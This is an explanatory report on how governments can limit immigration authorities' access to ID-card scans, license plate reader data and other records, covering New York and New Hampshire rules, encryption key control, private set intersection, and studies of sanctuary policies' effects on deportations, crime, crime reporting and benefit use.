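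The first draft of the law barred the city from keeping any copies, according to City Limits, but the police wanted to keep everything. Under the compromise, the city would keep scans for two years and could destroy all of them by December 31, 2016, three weeks before the next president took office.

After Donald Trump won the election, two Republican members of the State Assembly, Ronald Castorina and Nicole Malliotakis, asked for the scans under the state's Freedom of Information Law. They sued on December 5, and a Staten Island judge temporarily barred the city from destroying anything. The Village Voice's *Staten Island Republicans Block City’s Ability to Protect Undocumented IDNYC Users* reported that the request itself also kept the city from destroying the files, because an agency may not destroy requested records until it or a court decides whether to release them. Two days after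 the suit, the city decided it no longer needed the scans and would stop making new ones.

Police witnesses disagreed about the plan to destroy the files in *Matter of Castorina v de Blasio* (2017), a case in New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court. John Miller, the deputy police commissioner for intelligence, testified that keeping the files was the greater security risk because hackers could break into any network. Edward Mullins, who led the sergeants' union, replied that old addresses and relatives' names could help detectives find a suspect, but he agreed that police should open the files only in criminal cases.

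The little evidence on how the records were used favored Miller. About a million people had applied for the card, and Malliotakis said that only seven cardholders' records had been subpoenaed, according to The Daily Signal's *State Lawmakers Seek to Stop New York City From Destroying ID Records*.

The judge dismissed the case in April 2017, ruling that the information law requires agencies to disclose the records they have but not to keep any. The legislators sued again ten days later, in Manhattan, and DNAinfo (2017) reported that the city was still preserving the files because of the new case, which lasted until July 2019. In *Matter of Castorina v New York City Human Resources Admin* (2019), the New York Supreme Court put the number of scans at 886,491, including 376,692 of foreign passports. It held that privacy and safety exemptions protected the scans and that blacking out the personal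 details would take more than 66,000 hours.

Neither court ordered the city to release a scan. But for at least two and a half years after the deadline, exemptions in the public records law protected files that the city had meant to destroy. Those exemptions limit public requests and might not have stopped an ICE subpoena. The city had already given full application files to investigators who sent proper criminal subpoenas.

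The decision to stop scanning worked better, because nobody can request a copy that the city never made. But the city still keeps the application form and photograph, so a subpoena could reveal an applicant's name and face.

A city also has to keep the records it needs every day. A homeless shelter has to know who sleeps there, so New York had names to give when a judge enforced ICE's subpoena for the Bronx shelter. The order covers men charged with any of eight crimes, from murder to grand larceny (Sundaram, 2026, *ICE subpoena puts a spotlight on the last emergency migrant shelter*).

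### Deleting plate scans within three minutes

New Hampshire police must delete most license plate scans far sooner than Flock's usual 30 days. The New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated* requires police to purge each scan within three minutes, so that nobody can recover it. Police may keep a scan until a court case ends if it led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or if it identified a car in a missing person or wanted broadcast.

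Suppose a license plate reader scans 10,000 cars a day at a steady rate. Under the three-minute rule, it holds about 21 scans at any moment. Under a 30-day rule, it holds 300,000, enough to show when Elena drives to work and where she stops on the way home.

The statute also forbids police to record or transmit unmatched scans anywhere. Without that ban, a camera could immediately send each scan to a national network, and the copy there would remain after the local one was deleted. *Number Plate Scanning Device* (New Hampshire General Court, 2016) defines a plate reader as a device mounted on a vehicle and operated by an officer, so the law was written for patrol cars, not cameras on poles.

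Deleting plate records within three minutes does not prevent hotlist alerts, because the computer checks each plate against the list before the record is deleted. New Hampshire lets police look for the cars of people with outstanding warrants, but the statute does not specify whether these include ICE's administrative warrants. If they do, an officer could still get an alert when Elena's car passed.

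A new legislature could also change the rule. An earlier bill to allow the readers failed in 2014, partly because opponents expected the police to ask for more time. One of them, Neal Kurk, wrote that the state's police chiefs had made clear they would push for longer retention within three years, Government Technology reported. The legislature allowed the readers in 2016. A 2024 bill would have raised the limit from three minutes to 180 days, according to New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *SB428 (2024) Detail* (2024), but the limit did not change.

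The whole section expires on January 1, 2027, including both the permission to use the readers and the limit on keeping scans, so the repeal alone does not make clear what police could do afterward. Unlike the other three designs, this one has the advantage that a later legislature could not bring back scans police had already destroyed, even if it allowed longer retention.

#### What investigators lose

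Police object that they often learn which car matters only after the crime. If someone finds a body five weeks after a murder, records kept for 30 days no longer show which cars drove down the road that night. Records kept for three minutes can alert an officer to a car that police are already looking for, but they can't help police find a car they learn about later.

Nobody seems to have counted the cases that police lost this way, and many departments could not supply the numbers. Police in Bend, Oregon, keep no statistics on how often plate readers contributed to an arrest or citation, according to the local newspaper, the Bend Source. The most useful figure would be the age of each scan that helped solve a case. If nearly all of those scans were less than a week old, deleting scans after a week would do little harm to investigations.

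Legislatures have set limits without that figure. Oregon's limit is 30 days. The California Highway Patrol may keep scans for 60 days, according to California Assembly (2025), and longer if they are evidence or officers are investigating a felony. Such exceptions answer much of the objection, since police can save the relevant scans as soon as they know about a crime, but they don't help when nobody reports the crime until the data is gone.

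### Keys that only the local agency holds

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. Nearly every vendor encrypts police data, so the important question is who has the key.

*Surveillance, Profits, and the Police* (Stanley and Yu, 2026), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, examines how Flock and its competitor Axon store their data. Flock keeps its files on Amazon's computers and appears to use Amazon's service for managing encryption keys. Flock can control which of its own employees have access, but Amazon still holds the keys, and only Amazon's promises stop it from reading the data. The FBI's security policy for police data permits this but recommends against giving a cloud company the keys.

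With agency-only keys, the police station would encrypt each file before uploading it, and the company would store data it could not read.

Who holds the encryption key affects what ICE can get from the company. Axon told Kentucky legislators that it forwards subpoenas to the police agency that owns the data, but that it must obey a valid court order directed to Axon itself, and would warn the agency first if the law allowed (Axon (2026)). If only the agency had the key, the same order would produce scrambled files, along with any account details the company keeps unencrypted. To get readable files, ICE would have to go to the agency, which would know about the request and could fight it.

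Agency-only keys would also have prevented some accidental sharing. Federal immigration authorities queried Bend's Flock data 279 times in June 2025 because someone in the police department had left the national lookup turned on. If only the department had held the keys, Flock's servers could not have decrypted the data to run those searches, whatever the setting.

The main drawback is that the company could no longer search the data or run AI on it. An officer in one town could not search another town's cameras unless the two departments shared keys, and each department would need software on its own computers. Stanley and Yu think this setup would meet any police need, and that open AI models running locally are good enough to do the analysis. But they concede that a large company usually protects data better than a police department can. A department that lost its key would lose its data.

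#### Which products offer it

Few products for license plate data let agencies hold their own encryption keys. Oregon's chief information security officer, Ben Gherezgiher, told legislators in February 2026 that agencies using Axon do not hold theirs. Axon says its staff have no standing access and get in only to provide support that an agency requests.

The security camera company Verkada lets customers control their own encryption keys. Verkada's *Enterprise Controlled Encryption* states that the company cannot decrypt the data without the customer's authorization, and that a customer who loses access to its login provider loses the data. But Verkada's *Enterprise Controlled Encryption Device & Feature Compatibility* labels several video features "ECE Encrypted" and license plate recognition "Compatible". That probably means plate recognition works when this encryption is on but does not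 use the customer's keys.

An agency can also keep the data on its own computers. The Virginia Department of General Services' *Automatic License Plate Recognition Systems* (2025), which lists systems offered to the state's public agencies, marks Leonardo's system as on-premises only, but not Flock's, Axon's or Motorola's. Leonardo also offers agencies a separate cloud, according to its *Public Safety, Built on Trust*, so a city buying from Leonardo would need to ask which version it is getting.

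#### Oregon's undefined requirement

Oregon has tried to require by law that only the agency hold the keys to its data. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1516* (2026), which the governor signed on March 31, requires contracts for plate readers to provide "end-to-end encryption" but does not define the term. The Oregon Legislature's *Proposed Amendments to Senate Bill 1516* (2026) would have defined it to mean that only the agency that owned the data could decrypt it or give anyone access. KLCC (2026) reported that the committee passed the bill without that language, although Senator Floyd Prozanski, who led work on the bill, had wanted a more specific definition.

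The omission matters because companies use the phrase loosely. Flock Safety uses it for encryption "from camera to cloud storage", which protects the data on the way but doesn't stop the company from reading it once stored. Lookout Eugene-Springfield reported that privacy advocates had asked for a one-line fix, while a lobbyist for the state's police chiefs praised the bill's balance.

Contracts that agencies signed before the law took effect can run until they expire. Bend's contract with Axon lasts until July 2027. Prozanski later told the Bend Source that he was open to defining the term in a future session. A strict definition would exclude companies that keep a key for maintenance, as Axon does. Prozanski did not expect them to leave the Oregon market. If he is right, other states could probably demand the same.

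#### What defeats a local key

The agency can always unlock the data, so the key does not protect it from any order that binds the agency. By its own terms, Oregon's law does not prevent access under a judicial subpoena. Elena's city would be in the same position as New York with its shelter list, holding a readable file and arguing about relevance and burden.

An election can affect access to locked records as much as a court can, because a new sheriff who signs a 287(g) agreement also takes over the key and can use it the same day. A public records request can also reach a file that the agency can read, unless the state exempts it. Flock Safety says Oregon law exempts plate data, but Bend's policy still allows some disclosures after staff remove plates and faces.

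Alerts are another gap in local encryption. The camera has to read a plate before the scan is encrypted, and it can compare the plate with a hotlist at that moment. If the match goes straight to another agency, encryption protects only the stored copy.

### Separate compartments in a shared system

Agencies can share one system without pooling their records. Each has its own compartment, or partition, and decides who may search it. Similarly, the index of commercial drivers leaves the full files with the states.

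In its Kentucky testimony, Axon said that sharing on its plate reader service is off until an agency invites a particular partner and the partner accepts. The partner searches the owner's data where it sits, cannot share it onward within the system, and loses access when the owner withdraws the invitation. Federal accounts cannot take part. If the company's account is accurate, no single careless setting could open a city's cameras to the whole country, as happened in Bend.

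The drawback for detectives is that they have to arrange partnerships beforehand. If a stolen car turns up in a town outside the arrangement, it will not appear in their search.

Scans can still be used for immigration enforcement at Axon's most limited level of sharing, where a partner sees only the scans that match its own hotlist. A sheriff's office with a 287(g) agreement could put Elena's plate on its list for an immigration case and learn each time she passed a partner city's camera. Searches beyond the hotlist require an offense category, but the officer chooses it. Partners are barred from sharing results onward, but an officer could still read one to ICE over the phone.

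The compartments are also separated only by software that Axon runs. Axon could change that software, and a court could order Axon to retrieve the data. Encrypting each compartment with its owner's key would remove that weakness, but Axon's servers could then no longer run the searches that make a shared system useful.

### Matching two lists without showing them

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Each party locks its entries with a secret number, and applying both parties' locks to an entry gives the same result in either order.

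Suppose Washington's file contains three license plates and ICE is looking for two. A public rule turns each plate into a number. Washington locks a number by cubing it, dividing by 101 and keeping the remainder. ICE does the same but raises the number to the seventh power. They swap the locked numbers, and each applies its own lock to the numbers it receives.

| Plate | Whose list it is on | Number | Locked once | Locked twice |
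|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena's | Both | 12 | 11 by Washington, 38 by ICE | 29 |
| Driver B's | Washington's | 20 | 21 | 82 |
| Driver C's | Washington's | 35 | 51 | 15 |
| Driver D's | ICE's | 50 | 86 | 59 |

Elena's number becomes 29 on both sides because cubing and then taking the seventh power gives the same answer as doing them in the opposite order. Washington returns ICE's numbers in their original order, so ICE learns that its first plate is in the state's file. It learns nothing about drivers B and C except that the state has two other entries. Washington learns only how many plates ICE asked about. Anyone could reverse calculations with numbers this small by trial and error, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

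Google has used a version of the method since 2019 to warn people whose passwords have leaked. In 2015 Estonian researchers used a related technique, secure multiparty computation, to link government tax and education records without seeing anyone's file. No American police or immigration agency appears to use either method for the records in this dispute.

This method would suit some audits well, such as finding people enrolled in food assistance in two states without either state handing over its rolls. That would address part of the federal argument about fraud. The entries have to match exactly, though, so a misspelled name would hide a duplicate unless the states compared something like Social Security numbers.

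It works poorly in the immigration dispute because the state wants to withhold the answer itself. If ICE had five possible addresses for Elena from data brokers, it could test each against the state's file and learn which one the state had. ICE could also use a computer to submit all of the roughly 176 million possible plates with three letters and four digits, so the state would need to cap the number of entries in each request.

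Private matching would also hide the content of federal requests from the state. An ordinary Nlets log shows which plate a federal agent searched, but with private matching the state would know only that ICE had submitted a list of a certain length. The original file would still be on the state's computers, and a subpoena could force the state to hand it over or a new governor could allow access to it.

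## Do limits on sharing make people safer or less safe?

Researchers have found little evidence that limits on cooperation with ICE raise crime, and some evidence that Hispanic residents become less safe when local police help with immigration enforcement. But nearly all of these studies are about jails. Nobody seems to have measured how crime changes when a state closes its driver records to ICE or a city closes its license plate reader data to outsiders.

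People on both sides also conflate whether limits on sharing reduce deportations, whether they change crime, and whether they change people's willingness to call the police or sign up for benefits. The answers can differ. For example, a jail that ignores detainers could cut deportations sharply without changing crime, if few of the people it releases go on to commit another crime.

### Deportations

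The evidence on deportations is the clearest. David Hausman, then a researcher at Stanford, studied 296 large counties and 369,388 deportations, using the dates when counties adopted sanctuary policies between 2010 and 2015. According to the Stanford Immigration Policy Lab (2020), deportations that began with a county jail booking fell by a third after a county limited its cooperation, and crime did not measurably change. Deportations of people with no convictions fell by half, while deportations of people with violent convictions stayed about the same.

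That last result probably reflects the policies of the time, many of which still let jails hold people for serious crimes, as California's 2013 law did. It is weaker evidence about a place like Boston, whose police have honored no detainers since 2015. Hausman's measure also covers only deportations that begin at the jail, so if ICE later arrested some of the released people at home, total deportations would have fallen by less than a third.

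### Crime rates

Secure Communities sent jail fingerprints on to DHS. ICE could not start the program in every county at once, so for more than four years some counties were in it while similar ones were still waiting. *Does Immigration Enforcement Reduce Crime?* (Miles and Cox 2014) compared crime rates across those counties as they joined. It found no observable effect on the overall crime rate, although the program had led to about a quarter of a million detentions.

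A null result like this doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The FBI counted about 10 million serious violent and property crimes a year around 2010. If each of the 250,000 people detained would have committed one of those crimes within a year, detaining them would have cut the total by about 2.5 percent. A drop of that size would be easy to miss in county data, which move up and down by more. One serious crime each is a generous assumption, since around 20 percent of the people jails handed to ICE had no criminal charge or conviction.

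The result most favorable to supporters of sharing comes from *Did Secure Communities Lead to Safer Communities?* (Kang and Song, 2022), which used the same rollout but also considered whether neighboring areas had joined. Crime fell significantly in counties whose neighbors were also in the program. It did not fall significantly in counties whose neighbors were not, and it often rose in those neighboring areas. This supports the federal government's complaint about a patchwork of state rules, because it implies that enforcement reduces crime when everyone takes part and otherwise moves it to neighboring areas.

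Studies of sanctuary policies mostly find no effect on crime. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Sanctuary Cities and Crime* describes a study of 42 cities with formal policies, using crime data from 1999 to 2010. That study found no overall increase in crime and weaker evidence of a drop in property crime. In Senate testimony, Bier (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, counted a dozen studies in which limits did not lead to higher crime. That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because studies that use the same police statistics and cover overlapping years can share the same mistake.

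All of this work is open to error because police statistics include only crimes that police know about. If immigration enforcement makes victims afraid to report crimes, recorded crime can hold steady or fall while actual crime rises. This matters for Kang and Song's study too, because fear might spread furthest where a whole region has joined the program.

### What a single case can show

Supporters of sharing argue from individual cases rather than averages. If a jail releases someone ICE has asked for and that person then hurts somebody, they say, officials could have prevented it because the person was already in custody. Vaughan (2026), of the Center for Immigration Studies, told senators that Secure Communities, in its early years, had helped raise deportations of criminals from inside the country.

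The best-known example is the death of Kathryn Steinle, who was shot on a San Francisco pier on July 1, 2015. The man who shot her had been deported from the United States five times. That spring, federal prison officials sent him to San Francisco on an old marijuana charge. Prosecutors dropped it, and the sheriff's department released him without telling ICE, which had sent a detainer. A jury acquitted him of murder and manslaughter after his lawyers argued that the gun had gone off by accident. But if the jail had called ICE, he would almost certainly not have been on the pier.

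A case like this shows that a refusal can lead to a death. ICE had the data and knew where the man was, but the jail neither called ICE nor handed him over, so the rule that mattered was the one on calls and hand-overs. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2019 that the sheriff's policy did not violate Section 1373.

Individual cases can't show how often people commit new crimes after jails release them despite an immigration detainer. To measure that, researchers would need to follow everyone released this way, count their new arrests over a fixed period, and compare the results with those for similar people released with no detainer on file. Some people in both groups will commit crimes, and the policy is responsible only for the crimes that deportation would have prevented.

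Crimes that limits on sharing could have prevented rarely make the news. If a burglar stays free because an earlier victim was afraid to call the police, people are unlikely to connect the next break-in to a jail's policy on sharing records. Counting only the publicized cases would make any limit look dangerous, even one that prevented more crimes than it allowed.

### When victims stop calling the police

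*Community Engagement and Public Safety* (Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst, 2024) counts crimes that victims did not report to the police. It uses the National Crime Victimization Survey, which each year asks about 240,000 people whether they have been victims of a crime and, if so, whether they told the police. A restricted version of the survey shows each person's county, which allowed a comparison of Hispanic residents in counties that had joined Secure Communities with those in counties that joined last.

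Their theory starts from a criminal's expected cost, which they write in a form equivalent to:

cost = r × a × (x + p × D)

Here *r* is the chance that the victim reports the crime, *a* is the chance that police then catch the offender, *x* is the ordinary punishment, *p* is the chance that police refer the offender to immigration authorities, and *D* is the harm deportation does to the offender. Secure Communities raised *p*, which should deter people who can be deported. But victims also worry that they or their relatives will be referred, so *r* falls.

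Suppose *r* falls by 30 percent. An offender who is a citizen faces no risk of deportation, so the expected cost of a crime falls by 30 percent. For an offender who can be deported, the part in parentheses has to grow by about 43 percent to keep the expected cost the same, because 1 divided by 0.7 is about 1.43.

Before the program, Hispanic victims reported about 33 percent of crimes. The survey showed that this rate fell by about 9 percentage points, or about 30 percent. The share of Hispanic residents who were victims in a given month rose by 0.15 percentage points from 0.9 percent, a 16 percent increase. If the pattern held nationwide, that would mean 1.3 million additional crimes over two years, most of them thefts and burglaries. Non-Hispanic residents saw no change overall, although those in heavily Hispanic neighborhoods also became victims more often.

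Arrest records from 75 cities fit the theory. The Hispanic share of people arrested fell, as one would expect if non-Hispanic offenders had noticed that Hispanic victims were less likely to call the police.

#### How far to trust the result

The size of each estimate is uncertain. If crimes rose by 16 percent and the chance of reporting each one fell by 30 percent, reported crime should have dropped by about 19 percent, but the study found it unchanged. Sampling error may explain the gap. The estimated effect of reporting on crime also changed between drafts. The 2024 version of *Community Engagement and Public Safety* implied that a 10 percent drop in reporting raises crime by about 5 percent, while the 2026 version puts the increase at 7.9 percent.

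Frightened people might also have stopped answering the survey or stopped describing themselves as Hispanic. The economists calculated that even if everyone who dropped out was a Hispanic person who had not been a victim, this would explain at most 26 percent of the rise in crime. The equivalent assumption about people who stopped identifying as Hispanic would explain at most 20 percent. Together, the two would leave more than half of the rise unexplained.

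*Reconsideration of Secure Communities rollout* (Vargas Nunez, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that detainers, transfers to ICE and deportations began to rise when a state signed its agreement with ICE, on average more than 15 months before all of its counties had joined. This affects every study built on the rollout, because counties counted as not yet in the program were already partly affected by it. The error would usually make an effect look smaller than it was, so it is a bigger worry for the studies that found no effect than for the one that found a large effect.

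It may also matter less in big counties. Vargas Nunez and colleagues mainly measured whether a county had any detainers in a month, which apparently gives a rural county with one case as much weight as Los Angeles. Gonçalves and colleagues studied counties with more than 100,000 people, where the number of people ICE took from jails rose by about half on activation.

Even on a cautious reading, the study weakens the claim that Secure Communities made the public safer. For the whole population, it rules out a drop in crime of more than 3.3 percent. The 2.5 percent drop in the earlier calculation remains possible, but the central estimate is an increase of about 3 percent.

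#### Do immigrants report less in the first place?

*Are Immigrants Less Willing to Report Crime?*, by Vaughan, Camarota and Zeigler, uses the same survey to dispute the trust argument. The survey began recording citizenship and birthplace in 2017. From then through 2019, victims or others reported crimes against immigrants to the police at least as often as crimes against people born in the United States. The Cato Institute's *Immigrants Cut Victimization Rates, Boost Crime Reporting* reports that immigrants were 44 percent less likely than people born in the United States to be victims of violent crime from 2017 to 2023.

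These figures are reasonable evidence against the claim that immigrants in general avoid the police. They don't show how changes in enforcement affect reporting, because immigrants might have reported even more crimes without enforcement. Most immigrants are citizens or legal residents, so the average is also little evidence about someone in Elena's position. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *When immigrants are and aren’t afraid of reporting crime* objects that the data can't be used to assess domestic violence, a main reason for many sanctuary policies.

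#### Dallas in 2015

In 2015, ICE narrowed its targets to people with serious convictions. Dallas police record the ethnicity of people who report crimes, which few departments do reliably, so Jácome (2022), in *The effect of immigration enforcement on crime reporting*, could compare reports by Hispanic and non-Hispanic residents of the same neighborhoods before and after the change. Reports of serious crimes by Hispanic residents rose by about 4 percent, or roughly 1,200 extra reports in a year and a half. The Hispanic share of suspects and arrested people hardly changed, so the increase was probably due to more victims coming forward.

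The study covers only one city, and it cannot separate the effects of the federal change from those of a local one, because the county sheriff began screening detainers in a similar way that August. Neither change reduced data sharing, and the FBI still sent every fingerprint from the Dallas jail to DHS. People apparently became more willing to call the police because ICE was less likely to act on the information it received.

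Fear of enforcement may affect safety in ways that crime surveys miss. Cordova, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Immigration Enforcement and Child Maltreatment*, found that after counties joined Secure Communities, child protection agencies confirmed more cases of maltreatment of Hispanic children and a larger share of the allegations. The share could have risen partly because people were reporting only the worst cases. Econofact's *Can Heightened Immigration Enforcement Increase Crime?* (2025) cites research linking the program to fewer safety complaints and more injuries at workplaces with Hispanic workers.

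### Food, income and health coverage

The same fear seems to keep citizens from using benefits they are entitled to. Alsan and Yang (2018), in *Fear and the Safety Net*, studied households headed by Hispanic citizens without a high school degree. ICE cannot deport these citizens, but they may live with or near someone it can deport. Alsan and Yang compared their households with Black and white households in the same places, before and after the county joined Secure Communities. Use of food stamps fell by 2.1 percentage points from 21 percent, or about a tenth. Use of Supplemental Security Income, which pays poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by 30 percent.

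Several findings support fear as the reason. Households that had already used the programs, and so knew how to apply, also used them less. The decline was smaller in places with many Puerto Ricans, who are citizens, and Cubans, who then faced little risk of deportation. There was almost no decline in sanctuary cities.

An early abstract of *Fear and the safety net* reported that fewer people had enrolled under the Affordable Care Act, but the 2019 revision reports on Supplemental Security Income instead. The finding on health coverage therefore deserves less weight than the one on food stamps.

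If fear lowers enrollment, a sanctuary law might raise it. *Impact of county and state immigration policies on immigrant household enrollment* found that immigrant households use food assistance more in places with sanctuary policies and other policies that favor immigrants, though such places may also make it easier to apply. *State sanctuary policies and the immigration enforcement activities across US counties* (Eastus, Kravitz and colleagues, 2026) followed counties in 12 states that passed sanctuary laws between 2013 and 2021 and found no significant effect on Medicaid or food assistance. But the estimated range for food assistance in the counties with the most enforcement ran from 82 percent lower to more than six times as high, which is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

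None of this evidence covers the period since CMS began giving Medicaid data to ICE in 2025. State health officials have told the court that frightened families are leaving the program, but nobody appears to have published a study that separates the effect of the data sharing from that of other things that have frightened them since.

### Do plate readers solve crimes?

Police would lose more from limits on license plate data if the data solve many crimes, but there is little research on whether they do, even though plate readers are widely used. In an experiment published in 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues sent patrol cars with plate readers to randomly chosen crime hot spots in two neighboring parts of Virginia. Crime did not fall more there than at hot spots without the readers. In 2019, Christopher Koper and Lum studied a large network of readers and found some signs that police solved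 more car thefts and robberies.

Flock has claimed that police use its products to solve about 10 percent of all reported crime in the country. Even if that is right, the figure includes cases officers would have solved without the cameras. Measuring the cameras' effect requires comparing similar cases, or similar cities, with and without them.

This still doesn't quite address the effect of sharing limits, because a city that leaves the national network keeps its own cameras and can still search them. It loses access to other cities' sightings, and they lose access to its sightings. The homicide cases among San Francisco's outside searches suggest that some of those sightings would matter, but no one has counted how many cases depend on a camera in another state.

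### Why the research is about jails

Secure Communities changed how data was shared, so studies of its rollout come closest to testing the effects of sharing records. But jails usually honored detainers in those years, so it is hard to separate the effect of sharing data from the effect of handing people over. Once every county had joined, only custody rules varied from place to place, so researchers could study only those. Detainers also leave public records that anyone can count, while counts of driver queries have been much harder to get.

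Two results suggest that people react less to what ICE knows than to whether local police will hand them over. In Dallas, crime reports rose while fingerprint sharing continued. In sanctuary cities, the program barely affected benefits even though ICE got the same data as everywhere else. If people do react this way, closing a database might do little for trust unless residents hear about it and believe it.

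But that reasoning works poorly for driver records. An agent who looks up Elena's plate can arrest her at the next light, without any help from a jail. A limit on queries could therefore prevent arrests directly, which a limit on fingerprints could not do.

### Studies that would fill the gap

Several recent changes could serve as tests.

| Change | Possible comparison | What to measure | Main difficulty |
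|---|---|---|---|
| New York blocks ICE and CBP from driver records, December 2019 | Similar counties in Pennsylvania | Smuggling and trafficking cases solved, hit-and-run crashes, crime reports by Hispanic residents | The same law opened licenses to more immigrants, and the pandemic began three months later |
| Flock turns off national search for California agencies, March 2025 | Flock customers in states that kept it | Stolen cars recovered and cases solved, especially near the state line | Flock and the cities changed other settings soon afterward |
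| Flock ends out-of-state sharing by Virginia agencies, July 2025 | Border counties in Tennessee and North Carolina against counties farther away | Cases solved in those counties | Few cases may depend on a Virginia camera |
| Court limits Medicaid sharing for 22 states | States that did not sue | Enrollment of citizen children with immigrant parents | Families may not know which states the order covers, and ICE received barred data anyway |

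The national crime survey is too small to measure the effect of one state's rule. Washington has a little over 2 percent of the country's population, so roughly 5,600 of the 240,000 people surveyed each year would live there, and perhaps 800 of them would be Hispanic. At the rates in the Gonçalves study, those 800 people would describe about 85 crimes a year and would have reported 28 of them to the police. In a sample that small, the reporting rate could easily swing by 14 percentage points from one year to the next by chance alone, which is more than the whole effect of Secure Communities.

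Police records of the kind Dallas keeps would work much better, since they include every report rather than a sample. A year or two before blocking a federal agency, a state could ask a few large departments to start recording the ethnicity of people who report crimes. This would add another sensitive field to police files that the state would have to protect, but the departments could publish only neighborhood totals and delete the field from individual reports.

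States could also phase in limits on sharing so that researchers can measure their effects, much as the staggered rollout of Secure Communities let them do. If a legislature required every city to leave Flock's national network, it could draw lots to decide which cities left in January and which in July. Any difference in solved cases between the two groups during those six months would be good evidence of the limit's effect.
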